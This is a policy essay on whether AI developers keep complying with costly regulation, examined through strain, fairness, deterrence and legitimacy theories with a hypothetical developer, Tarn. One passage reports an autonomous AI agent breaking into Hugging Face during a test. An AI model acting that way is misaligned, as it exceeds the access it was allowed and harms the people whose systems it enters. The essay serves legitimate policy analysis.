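# Whether compliance with costly AI regulation lasts

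## What costly AI rules ask, and what it means for compliance to last

AI regulation consists of the laws, government programmes and voluntary commitments that govern how companies build and release artificial intelligence systems. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased decision-making software. Many of these laws barely affect frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. A smaller group of rules targets these companies and can burden them significantly. A costly regime is a set of rules, binding or voluntary, that makes a developer give up significant money, time or capability. Whether developers keep complying after the first year or two depends partly on what they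 must give up, which differs between the main kinds of rule.

### What the rules ask and who pays

Mandatory safety testing requires developers to examine a model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers, and often to let outsiders examine it too. The direct cost is staff and computing power. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written while the European Union was still negotiating its AI law, assumed that each model would need five people working full-time for three months on internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. Those two figures fit a system that costs about €2.4 million to build. Frontier models cost far more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026)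 puts the cost of a single 2026 frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Even at a million dollars per person per year, five people working for three months would cost $1.25 million, less than 1% of a $200 million programme.

Testers' wages matter little to a frontier developer compared with the wait while a model is tested. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal working unit at the frontier in 2026, ties up $3 billion to $5 billion of capital. At $4 billion spread over five years, the chips cost about $67 million a month, whether or not the finished model earns anything. A developer can use the chips for other work during testing, so this is not the cost of a delay, but it gives an idea of the bills that revenue from new models has to cover.

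Licensing goes further by barring a developer from releasing a model, or in stricter versions from operating at all, until an authority gives permission. The company and its investors bear the delay and the risk of refusal. Some versions add fees and personal risk for managers. Representative Pramila Jayapal, for example, has proposed federal AI charters modelled on the oversight of national banks. Companies would pay charter fees and seek reapproval every ten years, and executives would sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

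Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its safety plans, report serious incidents or describe its training data. This work looks cheap by comparison, though lawyers and engineers sometimes have to do it in a hurry. The guide *frontier ai regulations*, from the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, gives deadlines for incident reports of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The larger cost comes from what readers do with the information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that EU officials want summaries of training data partly so that copyright holders can find out whether a developer used their work and exercise their rights, which may mean a lawsuit against the developer.

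Compute limits restrict the computing power ("compute") that a developer may use, usually for training. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that regulators find this attractive because large chip clusters are hard to hide and easy to measure, and few companies make the chips. They explore several mechanisms, including physical limits on the networking between chips and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky training run. The developer ends up with a weaker model than it could have built and falls behind any rival outside the limit. Hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds of frontier development cost, so a cap that arrives after a company has bought its chips prevents it from fully using the largest item in its budget. Chip makers and cloud companies also lose sales.

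The same rule can burden some companies much more than others. When OpenAI called in June 2026 for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models, The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* pointed out that such reviews would favour large, well-funded firms and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A rule may therefore be expensive for a developer and still improve its position against competitors. Legislators can exempt small firms. California, for example, reserves its fuller duties for frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. Legislators can also spread the burden beyond developers. An earlier Californian bill, which failed, would have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

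### What exists in December 2026

The European Union has binding testing and disclosure rules, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. California's binding disclosure law took effect in January 2026. New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches one.

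The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Developers also signed an accord with the White House in which they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

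People disagree about how voluntary the review is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the review works as licensing. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement supports the point about delay. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a company would have to do to comply.

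General licensing by statute and legal limits on compute are only proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new American texts. The MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. No international cap on compute exists, but there are blueprints for international regulation, such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose title refers to the UN's nuclear inspectorate and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

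### Compliance, effect and survival

People who ask whether a rule "works" may be asking about compliance, effect, or survival. Compliance is conduct that matches what the rule requires, whatever the motive. The rule's effect is how it changes the risk. The rule survives if it remains law with its requirements intact.

A company can comply with a rule's wording without serving its purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch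 Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. As the bill is worded, a developer could comply fully without having to report a repeat of the incident that prompted it.

A rule may not survive even if every company complies with it. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 through a package of amendments. In the United States, Congress could override a state rule that developers fully obey. One federal bill, as first introduced, would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though a later outline from one of its sponsors would keep the stricter state laws.

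Compliance is stable if it continues when costs rise, rivals change course or public attention fades, and if it recovers after a lapse. A clean record alone doesn't establish this, because a company that has complied for three years with a rule that cost it nothing has shown very little about what it would do under pressure. A company that lapsed once and then resumed complying may have shown a good deal more.

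### Five forms of erosion

Erosion is a gradual decline in compliance or in what the rule demands. It is not always bad, since some tests turn out to be useless and a legislature is right to drop them. Erosion takes five forms, all of which can be illustrated with a hypothetical developer.

The cost of a mandatory testing period depends on how quickly a company's rivals catch up and whether they must wait too. A hypothetical AI company, Tarn, is required by its home country to give government testers two months with every new model before release. A new model earns Tarn an extra $100 million a month for as long as it is better than anything its rivals sell. Foreign rivals, which face no such rule, usually catch up within six months of the model being ready. Tarn would therefore earn an extra $600 million without the rule and $400 million with it, a loss of one-third. If rivals caught up in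 three months, Tarn would lose two-thirds. In general, the share lost is the delay divided by the length of the lead. If rivals also had to wait two months, Tarn would still earn the full $600 million, but two months later.

Tarn complies in the first year. Then a foreign rival speeds up, and the management looks for ways out.

The crudest is open violation. Tarn releases its next model after three weeks of testing, and pays the fine.

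A firm may instead choose token compliance, which means following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Tarn gives the model to the testers on time but with its most worrying functions switched off, then restores them after release as an "update". *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. It argues that high costs tempt firms to escape as much of the EU's AI Act as they can, while fines of up to 7% of global revenue make them careful to follow its wording. If that is right, a government that raises fines without improving inspections may see fewer outright violations but more token compliance.

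Tarn can also try to change the rule. Its lobbyists persuade the legislature to shorten the test from two months to two weeks, and the company then complies fully. Real rules are also shortened like this, though not always because of lobbying. An earlier version of the June order gave the US government up to 90 days with a new model, and the signed version gave it 30. KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House had scrapped the earlier signing over worries about innovation and Chinese competition. A government may have such worries without being lobbied.

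A company can escape a rule by relocating or leaving the market. Tarn, for example, could move its laboratory to a country with no testing law, or stop selling at home. Leaving a voluntary regime is easier, since the company only has to send a letter. Meta never joined the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, so it had no commitment there to erode (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

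In the last form, obsolescence, a rule can lose its effect without anyone doing anything wrong. The law's two-month testing period begins when Tarn wants to release a model. By the third year, Tarn uses its strongest models internally for months to write the code for their successors before it considers a release. The testers still get their two months, but the danger now arises during internal use, which the law does not cover. Sastry and colleagues foresaw a related problem when they listed progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of compute-based rules.

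An inspector who counts broken rules would notice only the open violation. In the other cases, Tarn either keeps a clean record or drops out of the statistics, so a government that only counted offences would think the regime was healthy. One form can also lead to another, as when Tarn threatens to leave in order to win a shorter test. If compliance were stable, Tarn would wait out its two months even when the foreign rival released early, or it might panic once, skip the test, admit it, and deliver the next model on time.

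### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why a developer in Tarn's position would stop complying. The strain explanation is that compliance breaks when the burden becomes too heavy for the developer to keep accepting, whatever it agreed to at the start. The unfairness explanation is that a developer that thinks the regulator treats it arbitrarily or without a hearing stops caring about the rule and withdraws, openly or inwardly. The penalties explanation is that a developer complies as long as it would lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. The rivals explanation is that a developer will accept the burden as long as enough of its competitors accept it too.

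Each explanation suggests a different way for a government to keep Tarn in the regime: lighten the test, listen to the company's objections, inspect more and fine more heavily, or bind the foreign competitor. Doing all of these at once would be hard, because a lighter test may protect less and heavier fines may add to the grievance. The choice depends heavily on whether a company can be strained or aggrieved at all. Scholars developed both ideas to describe people, and a company is an organisation of managers, engineers and shareholders who may not share a grievance. We also don't know whether compliance weakens over time or becomes routine, or whether technical progress makes a given rule more costly to obey or only less effective. The record of AI companies and AI laws is short, but it already offers some evidence on whether developers keep costly promises that no law enforces, and whether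 binding rules have held any better.

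## The first view: compliance breaks when the burden is too heavy to accept

The strain explanation draws on work by political philosophers, who have used the idea of strain to ask which promises people can honestly make, and by criminologists, who have used it to explain why people who share their society's ambitions break its laws. They were writing about citizens and young offenders, so applying their work to an AI developer takes some care.

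### Promises that people can keep

The political philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people who must agree on the basic principles of their society before they know what place they will have in it. The agreement is permanent, so nobody can renegotiate after ending up in a bad place. Each person therefore has to ask whether they could honour the agreement in the worst position it might put them in. Rawls calls the burden of honouring it the strains of commitment.

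He uses it to compare his own principles with the principle of average utility. His principles give everyone the same basic liberties and permit inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Average utility aims at the highest average welfare, which might require some people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives so that others gain more. Rawls doubts that anyone can sincerely promise to accept that.

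This view rests on a distinction between gambling and agreeing. A person can rationally take a gamble while planning to back out if it goes badly. He can't make a promise that way, because promising in good faith requires both intending to keep the promise and having reason to believe he can. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer whose government requires a two-month test before each release, also pledges to stop training if its models ever become dangerous enough. The pledge brings good publicity, and the managers think the danger is ten years off. Signing may be a sensible gamble, but by Rawls's standard it is a promise only if they have reason to think they would stop even with a rival one month behind.

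Rawls's worry is about lower prospects over a whole life, not about large sacrifices as such, so he sets aside emergencies in which everyone pitches in. He also accepts that fair principles may require large sacrifices from some people, such as those who profited from unjust institutions. Strain doesn't excuse breaking the agreement, either. Someone who agreed to the principle of average utility and ended up badly off would have no grounds for backing out, because he knew the risk when he agreed.

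In *Justice as fairness*, a restatement of the theory, Rawls (2001) also considers whether people who live under a set of principles would go on supporting them. He describes two reactions to excessive strain. In the harsher one, people become "sullen and resentful" and are ready to protest violently when the occasion arises. In the milder one, they become "withdrawn and cynical" and retreat from political society into their own circle. They may go on obeying, but they no longer regard the principles as their own.

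A measure that prevents revolt may not stop people from withdrawing. Rawls grants that a guaranteed income covering the needs of a decent life would keep the poorest from violence, but he thinks it would probably not be enough to make them feel part of their society. For that, they would also have to see how other people's advantages work to their good. Similarly, a government might pay Tarn enough compensation for an AI rule to stop the company from suing, while Tarn's engineers went on filling in the safety forms without thinking about them.

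### A truce or a settled allegiance

A government's arrangements can last simply because it has enough persuasion or force to keep people in line. Rawls wants citizens instead to support just institutions because they have grown up under them and understand the reasons for them. *A Theory of Justice* already calls a conception of justice stable when living under it gives people the matching sense of justice. *Strains of commitment* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, uses the phrase "stability for the right reasons" and explains that a society whose principles impose excessive strains may hold together without it, but largely through coercion, false beliefs and alienation.

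Rawls contrasts this with a truce, which he calls a modus vivendi. Two hostile states sign a treaty worded so that neither gains by breaking it. Both remain ready to pursue their aims at the other's expense, and will do so if conditions change. Rawls's example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. They tolerated each other only because neither could win, and toleration would have ended if one side had become dominant. A group therefore shows real allegiance if it keeps to the arrangement after becoming strong enough to do without it.

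In AI, this test can distinguish between two companies with identical records. Tarn and a foreign rival might both wait two months before every release for five years. Tarn would be waiting because its managers believe in the tests, and the rival because it fears how Tarn would react if it stopped waiting. An inspector would see no difference until the rival was so far ahead that it no longer had to care how Tarn reacted.

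Rawls suggests that people who first accept a truce reluctantly may also come to value what it achieves, and that their trust grows as they watch others do their part. Toleration developed in this way. But he says this change takes generations, and the oldest binding rules for frontier AI are only a few years old.

### Ambition without permitted means

While Rawls asks what people could promise, the sociologist Robert Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, asked what they do when lawful effort doesn't get them what they have learned to want. Merton argued that society itself creates much of the pressure to commit crime, whereas many of his contemporaries blamed biological drives that society had failed to restrain. Society teaches people which goals are worth having and limits how they may pursue them. If it praises the goal far more than it supports the permitted means, some people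 will use whatever means are effective, even if they aren't permitted.

Merton's main example was money in the United States. In one part of Chicago, residents had absorbed the national ideal of wealth but could find little work except manual labour, which paid badly and carried little prestige. Organised vice paid much better. Merton stressed that poverty alone did not lead to crime. He observed that the two were less closely linked in southeastern Europe than in the United States, and attributed the difference to the American belief that everyone should aim for the same success.

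Merton listed five ways people adapt to the goals and rules around them. A compute cap is a fairly close parallel, because it leaves a company's goals unchanged but removes one of the main means of achieving them. Suppose Tarn's government limits every training run to half the computing power Tarn had planned to use.

| Adaptation | Goal of leading the field | Rule limiting compute | What Tarn might do |
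|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Keeps it | Keeps it | Work on better algorithms and data, and train the best model the cap allows |
| Innovation | Keeps it | Drops it | Split an oversized run between two subsidiaries and report each half separately |
| Ritualism | Drops it | Keeps it | Stop trying to lead, sell modest models and file every compute report on time |
| Retreatism | Drops it | Drops it | Neglect both its research and its reports, and drift out of frontier development |
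| Rebellion | Replaces it | Replaces it | Campaign to end the commercial race and build a joint public laboratory under new rules |

By "innovation", Merton meant the use of forbidden but effective means. The word is confusing here because the company that conforms is the one that has to invent something. Token compliance also counts as innovation, because the company still wants to win and has given up only on the rule's purpose. It differs from ritualism, though both produce tidy paperwork, because a ritualist Tarn actually stays under the cap and so gives a regulator little to fear.

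Merton's scheme has no obvious place for ordinary lobbying. Rebellion in his sense means working for new goals as well as new rules, but a company that lobbies for a higher cap wants to pursue the same goal with more chips. This is a gap if the theory is to cover AI companies, because changing the rule is often their cheapest option.

How a person responds depends on how strongly they have absorbed the goal of success and the rules for pursuing it. Someone who cares about success but little about the rules will innovate, while someone strongly attached to the rules will give up the goal and keep to the ritual. Retreatism, the rarest response, follows repeated failure in someone strongly attached to both. The categories describe how someone acts in a particular situation, not their whole character, so Tarn could conform to the compute cap and cheat on its incident reports.

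Merton also thought that people needed satisfaction from taking part in a competition as well as from winning it. When only victory counts, they become less willing to follow the rules. Athletes foul their opponents, and a card player deals himself four aces or, in the extreme case, cheats at solitaire. Merton extended the argument to states, which in pursuing national power had come to treat treaties as "scraps of paper" and undeclared war as a convenient evasion.

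*Anomie and Strain* (2003) argues that Merton's article contains two theories, and that a critic can reject one and keep the other. Strain theory is about people whose path to the goal is blocked, while anomie theory is about rules that weaken when a society exalts the goal too much. Applied to AI, strain theory suggests that the likely offender is a company that can't win under the cap. Anomie theory suggests that the leader may cheat as well, because nobody in the industry gets much credit for winning within the rules.

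### Agnew's general strain theory

Criminologists usually tested the older strain theory by comparing what young people hoped for with what they expected to get, and these tests gave it little support. Agnew (1992), in *Foundation for a General Strain Theory of Crime and Delinquency*, tried to save the theory by broadening it. For Agnew, strain arises whenever others treat a person in an unwanted way, whether by blocking a goal, taking away something the person values, or imposing something unpleasant. The resulting emotions, especially anger, create pressure to act, and crime is one possible response.

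AI rules can impose all three kinds of strain. A compute cap blocks a goal, repeated inspections are unpleasant, and an order to withdraw a model takes away a product that customers already use, as happened to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026. In this theory, anger depends on blaming someone else for the strain. A chip shortage might cost Tarn as much as a compute cap does, but with the cap, the managers have someone to resent.

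Nine years later, Agnew (2001) narrowed the theory in *Building on the Foundation of General Strain Theory* by setting out the kinds of strain most likely to lead to crime. These are strains that people see as unjust and large, that go with weak social control, and that create some pressure or incentive to offend. Unfair treatment by officials can make a burden seem unjust, though the unfairness explanation gives such treatment a much larger role than strain theory does.

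Tarn's two-month test could meet all of these conditions. The managers may think it unjust that foreign companies don't have to wait. The loss is large when the company's lead is short. Control is weak if the inspectors can't tell which model they are testing. An early release brings in money straight away. Without the last two conditions, the managers may be just as angry, but they have less opportunity and less reason to cheat.

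A survey of 1,380 New Jersey adolescents found that Agnew's kinds of strain had a relatively substantial effect on delinquency and drug use, which the researchers described as qualified support for the theory. Such a survey can show that strained teenagers offend more, but it can't easily show which came first, since a teenager who steals will probably have more trouble with parents and teachers afterwards. Paternoster and Mazerolle (1994), in *General Strain Theory and Delinquency*, considered the earlier tests supportive but too flawed for firm conclusions, and used the first two waves of the National Youth Survey, which interviewed the same young people repeatedly.

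Researchers have found it harder to establish who offends under strain. *The effects of criminal propensity and strain on later offending* followed serious adolescent offenders over time to test Agnew's later claim that strain leads to crime only in combination with certain personal traits and situations. Young people who had been victims of crime, or had seen others become victims, were more likely to behave antisocially afterwards, whether their criminal propensity was high or low. This supports the view that strain matters, but not the claim that it matters only for certain people. Thaxton and Agnew (2018), in *When Criminal Coping is Likely*, called the mixed results on such conditions a central problem for the theory. In their own analysis, propensity did change the effect of strain on offending, but the size of the change varied with the level of propensity.

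If something similar held for companies, a regulator could not safely assume that a developer with a reputation for caution would comply with rules that a reckless developer had found too burdensome to follow.

### What the view predicts for AI rules

None of these authors wrote about AI regulation, so the predictions have to be pieced together from their arguments.

A developer is most likely to stop complying when a burden keeps it from its central goal and has no end date. Money alone matters less, since a frontier developer can pay its testers' wages for decades without giving up anything it cares about. A permanent compute cap, however, may stop it from ever building the model it exists to build. A six-month halt after an accident should be easier to accept than a permanent cap that costs the same each month, because the halt resembles the emergencies that Rawls set aside.

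The burden can also grow while the rule stays the same. If rivals catch up with Tarn in two and a half months instead of six, its two-month test costs it 80% of the extra revenue from a new model instead of a third. To keep Tarn in the regime by holding the loss at a third, the government would have to cut the test to 25 days, giving up more than half of the testing time.

Companies close behind the leader should feel the most strain. They want to win as badly as the leader does, and a cap makes it harder to catch up by spending more. A firm that makes translation software with a tiny fraction of the permitted compute has no reason to resent the cap, just as Merton's poor Europeans were less tempted by a fortune that nobody expected them to make. Developers that signed a pledge without seriously considering its worst case should also be at risk of breaking it.

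Whether a developer complies also depends on its legal alternatives. *Gender Disparities in Pandemic-Related Strains, Digital Coping Strategies, and Protective Mechanisms*, a study of young migrant workers in China, summarises earlier work on when strain leads to delinquency. Delinquency is more likely when people have few legitimate ways to solve their problem, are unlikely to be caught and are already inclined to offend. A large AI company has lawyers, lobbyists and offices in several countries, so it would probably seek an exemption or move a project abroad before breaking the law. A smaller developer with the same ambition but fewer legal options might break the law sooner.

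The theories suggest that compliance fails after a change in circumstances, such as a rival's sudden advance, rather than after a certain number of years. A company that has complied for five years could stop within a month. The theories also suggest that forbidden shortcuts can begin as soon as the lawful route looks hopeless and the company is angry about it. Retreat should come much later, since Merton traces it to continued failure.

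Higher costs would also tempt a company to break a rule under the penalties explanation, so a violation after a cost increase doesn't show which explanation is right. If the strain explanation is right, Tarn should cheat more when it loses $200 million to a test its managers consider pointless than when it loses the same amount to a test they believe in, even with identical fines and inspections. A company that only compared gains and losses would behave the same way in both cases. Merton connected the two explanations by arguing that strain wears away people's attachment to the rules until only advantage and fear of punishment govern them. Too great a burden may therefore create a need for heavier penalties later.

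A regulator that took this view would reduce the burden where possible and put an end date on the rest. It would also look for other ways to help compliant companies succeed. Merton held that the sacrifices of following the rules need some reward. A government could, for instance, reserve its own AI contracts for developers that stay under the cap.

### Where the view is open to doubt

Most people under strain don't break the law, which makes strain look like a weak explanation for lawbreaking. Merton called conformity the most common adaptation in every society, and Agnew says that only some ways of coping involve crime. People also cope by persuading themselves that the loss was small or by finding a lawful way to end the trouble.

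The defenders can answer that strain only has to raise the risk, and a modest increase matters when each failure is serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are eight frontier developers and each has a 5% chance of seriously violating a cap in a given year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 34%. If strain doubles each company's risk to 10%, nine in ten still comply on average, but the chance of at least one violation rises to 57%. This answer is more useful for policy than for explanation, since it doesn't tell the regulator which company to watch. Agnew's conditions were supposed to do that, but the evidence on the personal traits involved is mixed. *The empirical status of general strain theory*, a conference paper that set out to pool the studies since 1992, described the theory's overall standing as still unknown despite the large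 number of tests.

Critics can also object that strain is hard to measure apart from its result. If the only sign that a burden was too heavy is that the company broke the rule, the theory describes the violation without explaining it. Criminologists try to avoid this circularity by measuring strain and rule-breaking separately. *Perceived injustice and delinquency* treated the sense of injustice, anger and rule-breaking as different variables in a sample of students from 12 New Hampshire schools, and accounted for self-control and other influences. Agnew also distinguishes objective strain, meaning conditions that most members of a group would dislike, from subjective strain, meaning how a particular person feels about them. *Rank, strain, and corruption among Chinese public officials* considers this distinction in a setting closer to company management than a school is.

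For AI rules, the objective part is manageable. A regulator could record in advance how much of a developer's lead is lost to a test, or how many of its chips a cap leaves idle, then check whether the companies with the highest figures lapsed first. The subjective part is much harder. A teenager gains little by telling a researcher that life is unfair, but Tarn's managers get a shorter test if they convince the government that the present one is unbearable, so their complaints are poor evidence of what they can bear.

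A different problem with using Rawls is that his argument concerns the basic institutions of a society, which people enter by birth and leave only by death. He distinguishes these from voluntary associations, and he treats stability as a property of a conception of justice, not of a set of institutions. A developer can sell its chips and go into another business. Its shareholders may lose money, but a compute cap doesn't deprive anyone of basic rights for life. Nothing in Rawls implies that an industry rule is unjust because a company finds it hard to accept.

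His point about good faith still holds despite this objection, because it rests on what it means to make an agreement. It is fair to ask a company that signs a pledge whether it would keep its word in the worst case the pledge covers. The point is weaker for a statute, which binds companies whether or not they agreed to it.

Rawls also gives a reason to doubt that strain explains noncompliance by the largest developers. He thinks the least advantaged are the most likely to suffer excessive strain. When the more advantaged fail to comply with fair institutions, he says, it is because their greater power exposes them to more temptation, not because the institutions place heavy demands on them. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars breaks a safety rule that delays it by a few weeks, temptation may be the better explanation, and a lighter rule would then do little to remove it.

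## The second view: unfair treatment leads to defiance and withdrawal

Lightening a rule may do little good if the developer's real complaint is about how the government imposed it. Judges in Chicago's traffic court used to dismiss minor cases when drivers turned up in person, assuming the trip to court was punishment enough. The social psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed these drivers and reports in *Obeying the Law in America* that they were angry, even though they left with no fine and no record, because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a decision about the ticket.

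If people can resent treatment that places no burden on them, perhaps they can also accept a heavy burden when they are treated fairly. Tyler found that people who feel fairly treated by police and judges are more willing to accept decisions that go against them, even if they don't expect punishment for refusing. On this view, Tarn, the hypothetical developer, might put up with its two-month test if the agency heard its objections and explained its decision. It might evade a two-week test that the agency announced without warning or explanation.

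### Unfair shares and unfair procedure

A developer can object that its share of the burden is unfair, or that the regulator reached its decisions unfairly. Psychologists call the first kind of fairness distributive justice and the second procedural justice.

Fair shares are hard to define even for a simple rule. If every developer has to wait two months, a company with a short lead loses a larger fraction of its extra revenue than one with a long lead, and will call the rule unfair. If the government makes the losses equal instead, the company with the long lead has to wait longer and will call that unfair.

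Tyler finds that people usually care about four things in a procedure: having a chance to state their case, neutral decisions based on facts and consistent rules, officials who respect their dignity and rights, and officials who are honest with them and consider their needs. Each of these typically matters more than whether an official's order is itself fair or favourable when people decide whether to accept it. An agency that grants waivers without stating its criteria fails on neutrality. So does one that keeps its testing standards secret, because a developer then can't tell whether its competitors had to meet the same ones.

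Tyler also observes that people from different economic and ideological groups disagree about which outcomes are fair but largely agree about what makes a procedure fair. Eight AI companies would probably never agree on how to divide the cost of testing, but they might agree that each should get a hearing before the same panel.

However, fair procedure may not make up for very unfair shares. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's main book, points out that revolutionary leaders talk mostly about who gets what. She suggests that a government may not gain much time by letting citizens speak freely about a food shortage. Valerie Braithwaite (2009), in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, mentions another limit from Tyler's own later studies, which is that people judge an authority from outside their own group more by its decisions and less by how it treats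 them. An American or Chinese developer might therefore care less about getting a polite hearing in Brussels than about what the European rule costs.

### Tyler's Chicago study

Tyler's best-known evidence comes from a survey he published in 1990 as *Why People Obey the Law*. In spring 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents, and a year later they interviewed 804 of them again. They asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, what they thought of the police and courts, and whether they had dealt with either in the past year. Because the survey interviewed the same people twice, Tyler could check whether changes in their respect for the authorities went with changes in their behaviour.

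Tyler compared three influences on compliance. Personal morality, meaning whether people thought the forbidden act was wrong, was the strongest. Legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to be obeyed, came second. The risk of being caught and punished had some influence of its own, but the least. Tyler considers this weak effect typical and cites a review of research on drug use, in which people's estimates of the risk explained only about 5% of the variation in use. He concentrated on legitimacy because the authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. His data suggested that legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the police and courts followed fair procedures.

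If developers resembled Chicago residents, a regulator would increase compliance most by testing for dangers that their engineers take seriously, less by being fair, and least by raising the fine.

The comparison favours legitimacy, though, because hardly anyone expects to be caught littering and few people gain much by it, so fear of punishment had little chance to affect behaviour. Tarn, by contrast, loses $200 million each time it waits. The people surveyed also reported on their own behaviour, and those who like to appear respectable may exaggerate both their respect for the police and their obedience. Only 291 people in the second round had dealt with the police or courts when they had something at stake. Hamilton praises the study's design, but warns that several causal models could fit the same data and that the results from the repeated interviews most need replication.

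### When a penalty backfires

Tyler's survey was about obedience in general. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, asked what happens after an authority punishes someone. Studies had found that punishment sometimes reduces later offending, sometimes increases it and sometimes makes no difference. Sherman called the increase "defiance" and attributed it to a proud and shameless reaction to the penalty.

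His theory has four conditions for defiance. The offender must think the penalty unfair. He must also feel that it brands him as a bad person, when it should condemn only what he did. His ties to the authority, or to the community it represents, must be weak. Finally, he must refuse to acknowledge the shame that the penalty has caused him. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, set out what the theory predicts for an offender who considers the penalty unfair:

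| | Accepts the shame | Denies the shame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | Offends less | No effect |
| Weak ties | No effect, or offends less | Offends more |

Suppose the agency fines Tarn $50 million for releasing a model after three weeks of testing. Tarn's managers know that another company did the same and was not fined. In its public statement, the agency attacks Tarn's character and barely mentions the model's release. If Tarn also earns most of its money abroad, hardly knows the agency's staff and insists that it has nothing to be ashamed of, Sherman's theory predicts that Tarn will release more models early. The fine may still deter other developers that read about it. Sherman notes that a penalty can make the wider community comply even if whoever was punished stops complying.

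Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had at least one police contact. Of the men who thought the police had treated them fairly the first time, 52% had further contacts. Among men with weak ties who thought the treatment unfair or stigmatising, the figure was 79% for those who accepted the shame and 67% for those who denied it. The theory predicts that the men who denied the shame should have more further contacts than those who accepted it, but only 12 men denied it, eight of whom had further contacts.

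The measures were also rough. Men who had finished high school counted as having strong ties, and men who said they had feared nothing after the police contact counted as denying shame. The group who thought their treatment fair included both graduates and dropouts, so some of the gap between 52% and 79% may reflect dropping out of school rather than how the police treated the men. The study fits the idea that unfairness does most harm where ties are weak, but it gives little support to the idea that shame plays a role.

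Criminologists disagree about how often penalties backfire. John Braithwaite (2018) thinks that under most conditions punishment provokes more crime through defiance than it prevents through deterrence. Sherman (2014) is more cautious, and says in *Experiments in criminal sanctions* that the reasons similar punishments have such different effects remain largely unpredictable. Regulators therefore can't yet use the theory to predict which fines will backfire.

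### Five postures toward authority

An aggrieved company may also obey the rule but withdraw inwardly, like the cynical citizens Rawls described. Valerie Braithwaite studies such reactions through "motivational postures", the attitudes by which people show an authority how they regard it and how much distance they want from it. She describes five, and Tarn could adopt any of them toward the testing agency.

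- **Commitment:** Tarn believes in the tests, builds them into its own development process and may do more than the law asks.
- **Capitulation:** Tarn does whatever the testers tell it to do, mainly to avoid trouble, and gives little thought to the purpose.
- **Resistance:** Tarn regards the agency as oppressive or incompetent, says so, and disputes its findings.
- **Disengagement:** Tarn no longer cares what the agency thinks of it, and puts itself out of reach psychologically even if it still sends in the forms.
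- **Game playing:** Tarn searches the law for opportunities for token compliance.

A company can hold several postures at once, and it can oppose an authority without opposing its goals. *Policing Child Protection* (Braithwaite and Ivec, 2022) reports a survey of 387 people in Australia whose work involved contact with child protection authorities. Welfare and family workers, who presumably care about children as much as the authorities do, were the most likely to be resistant or disengaged. Tarn's own safety engineers could be the agency's harshest critics because they know what a good test looks like.

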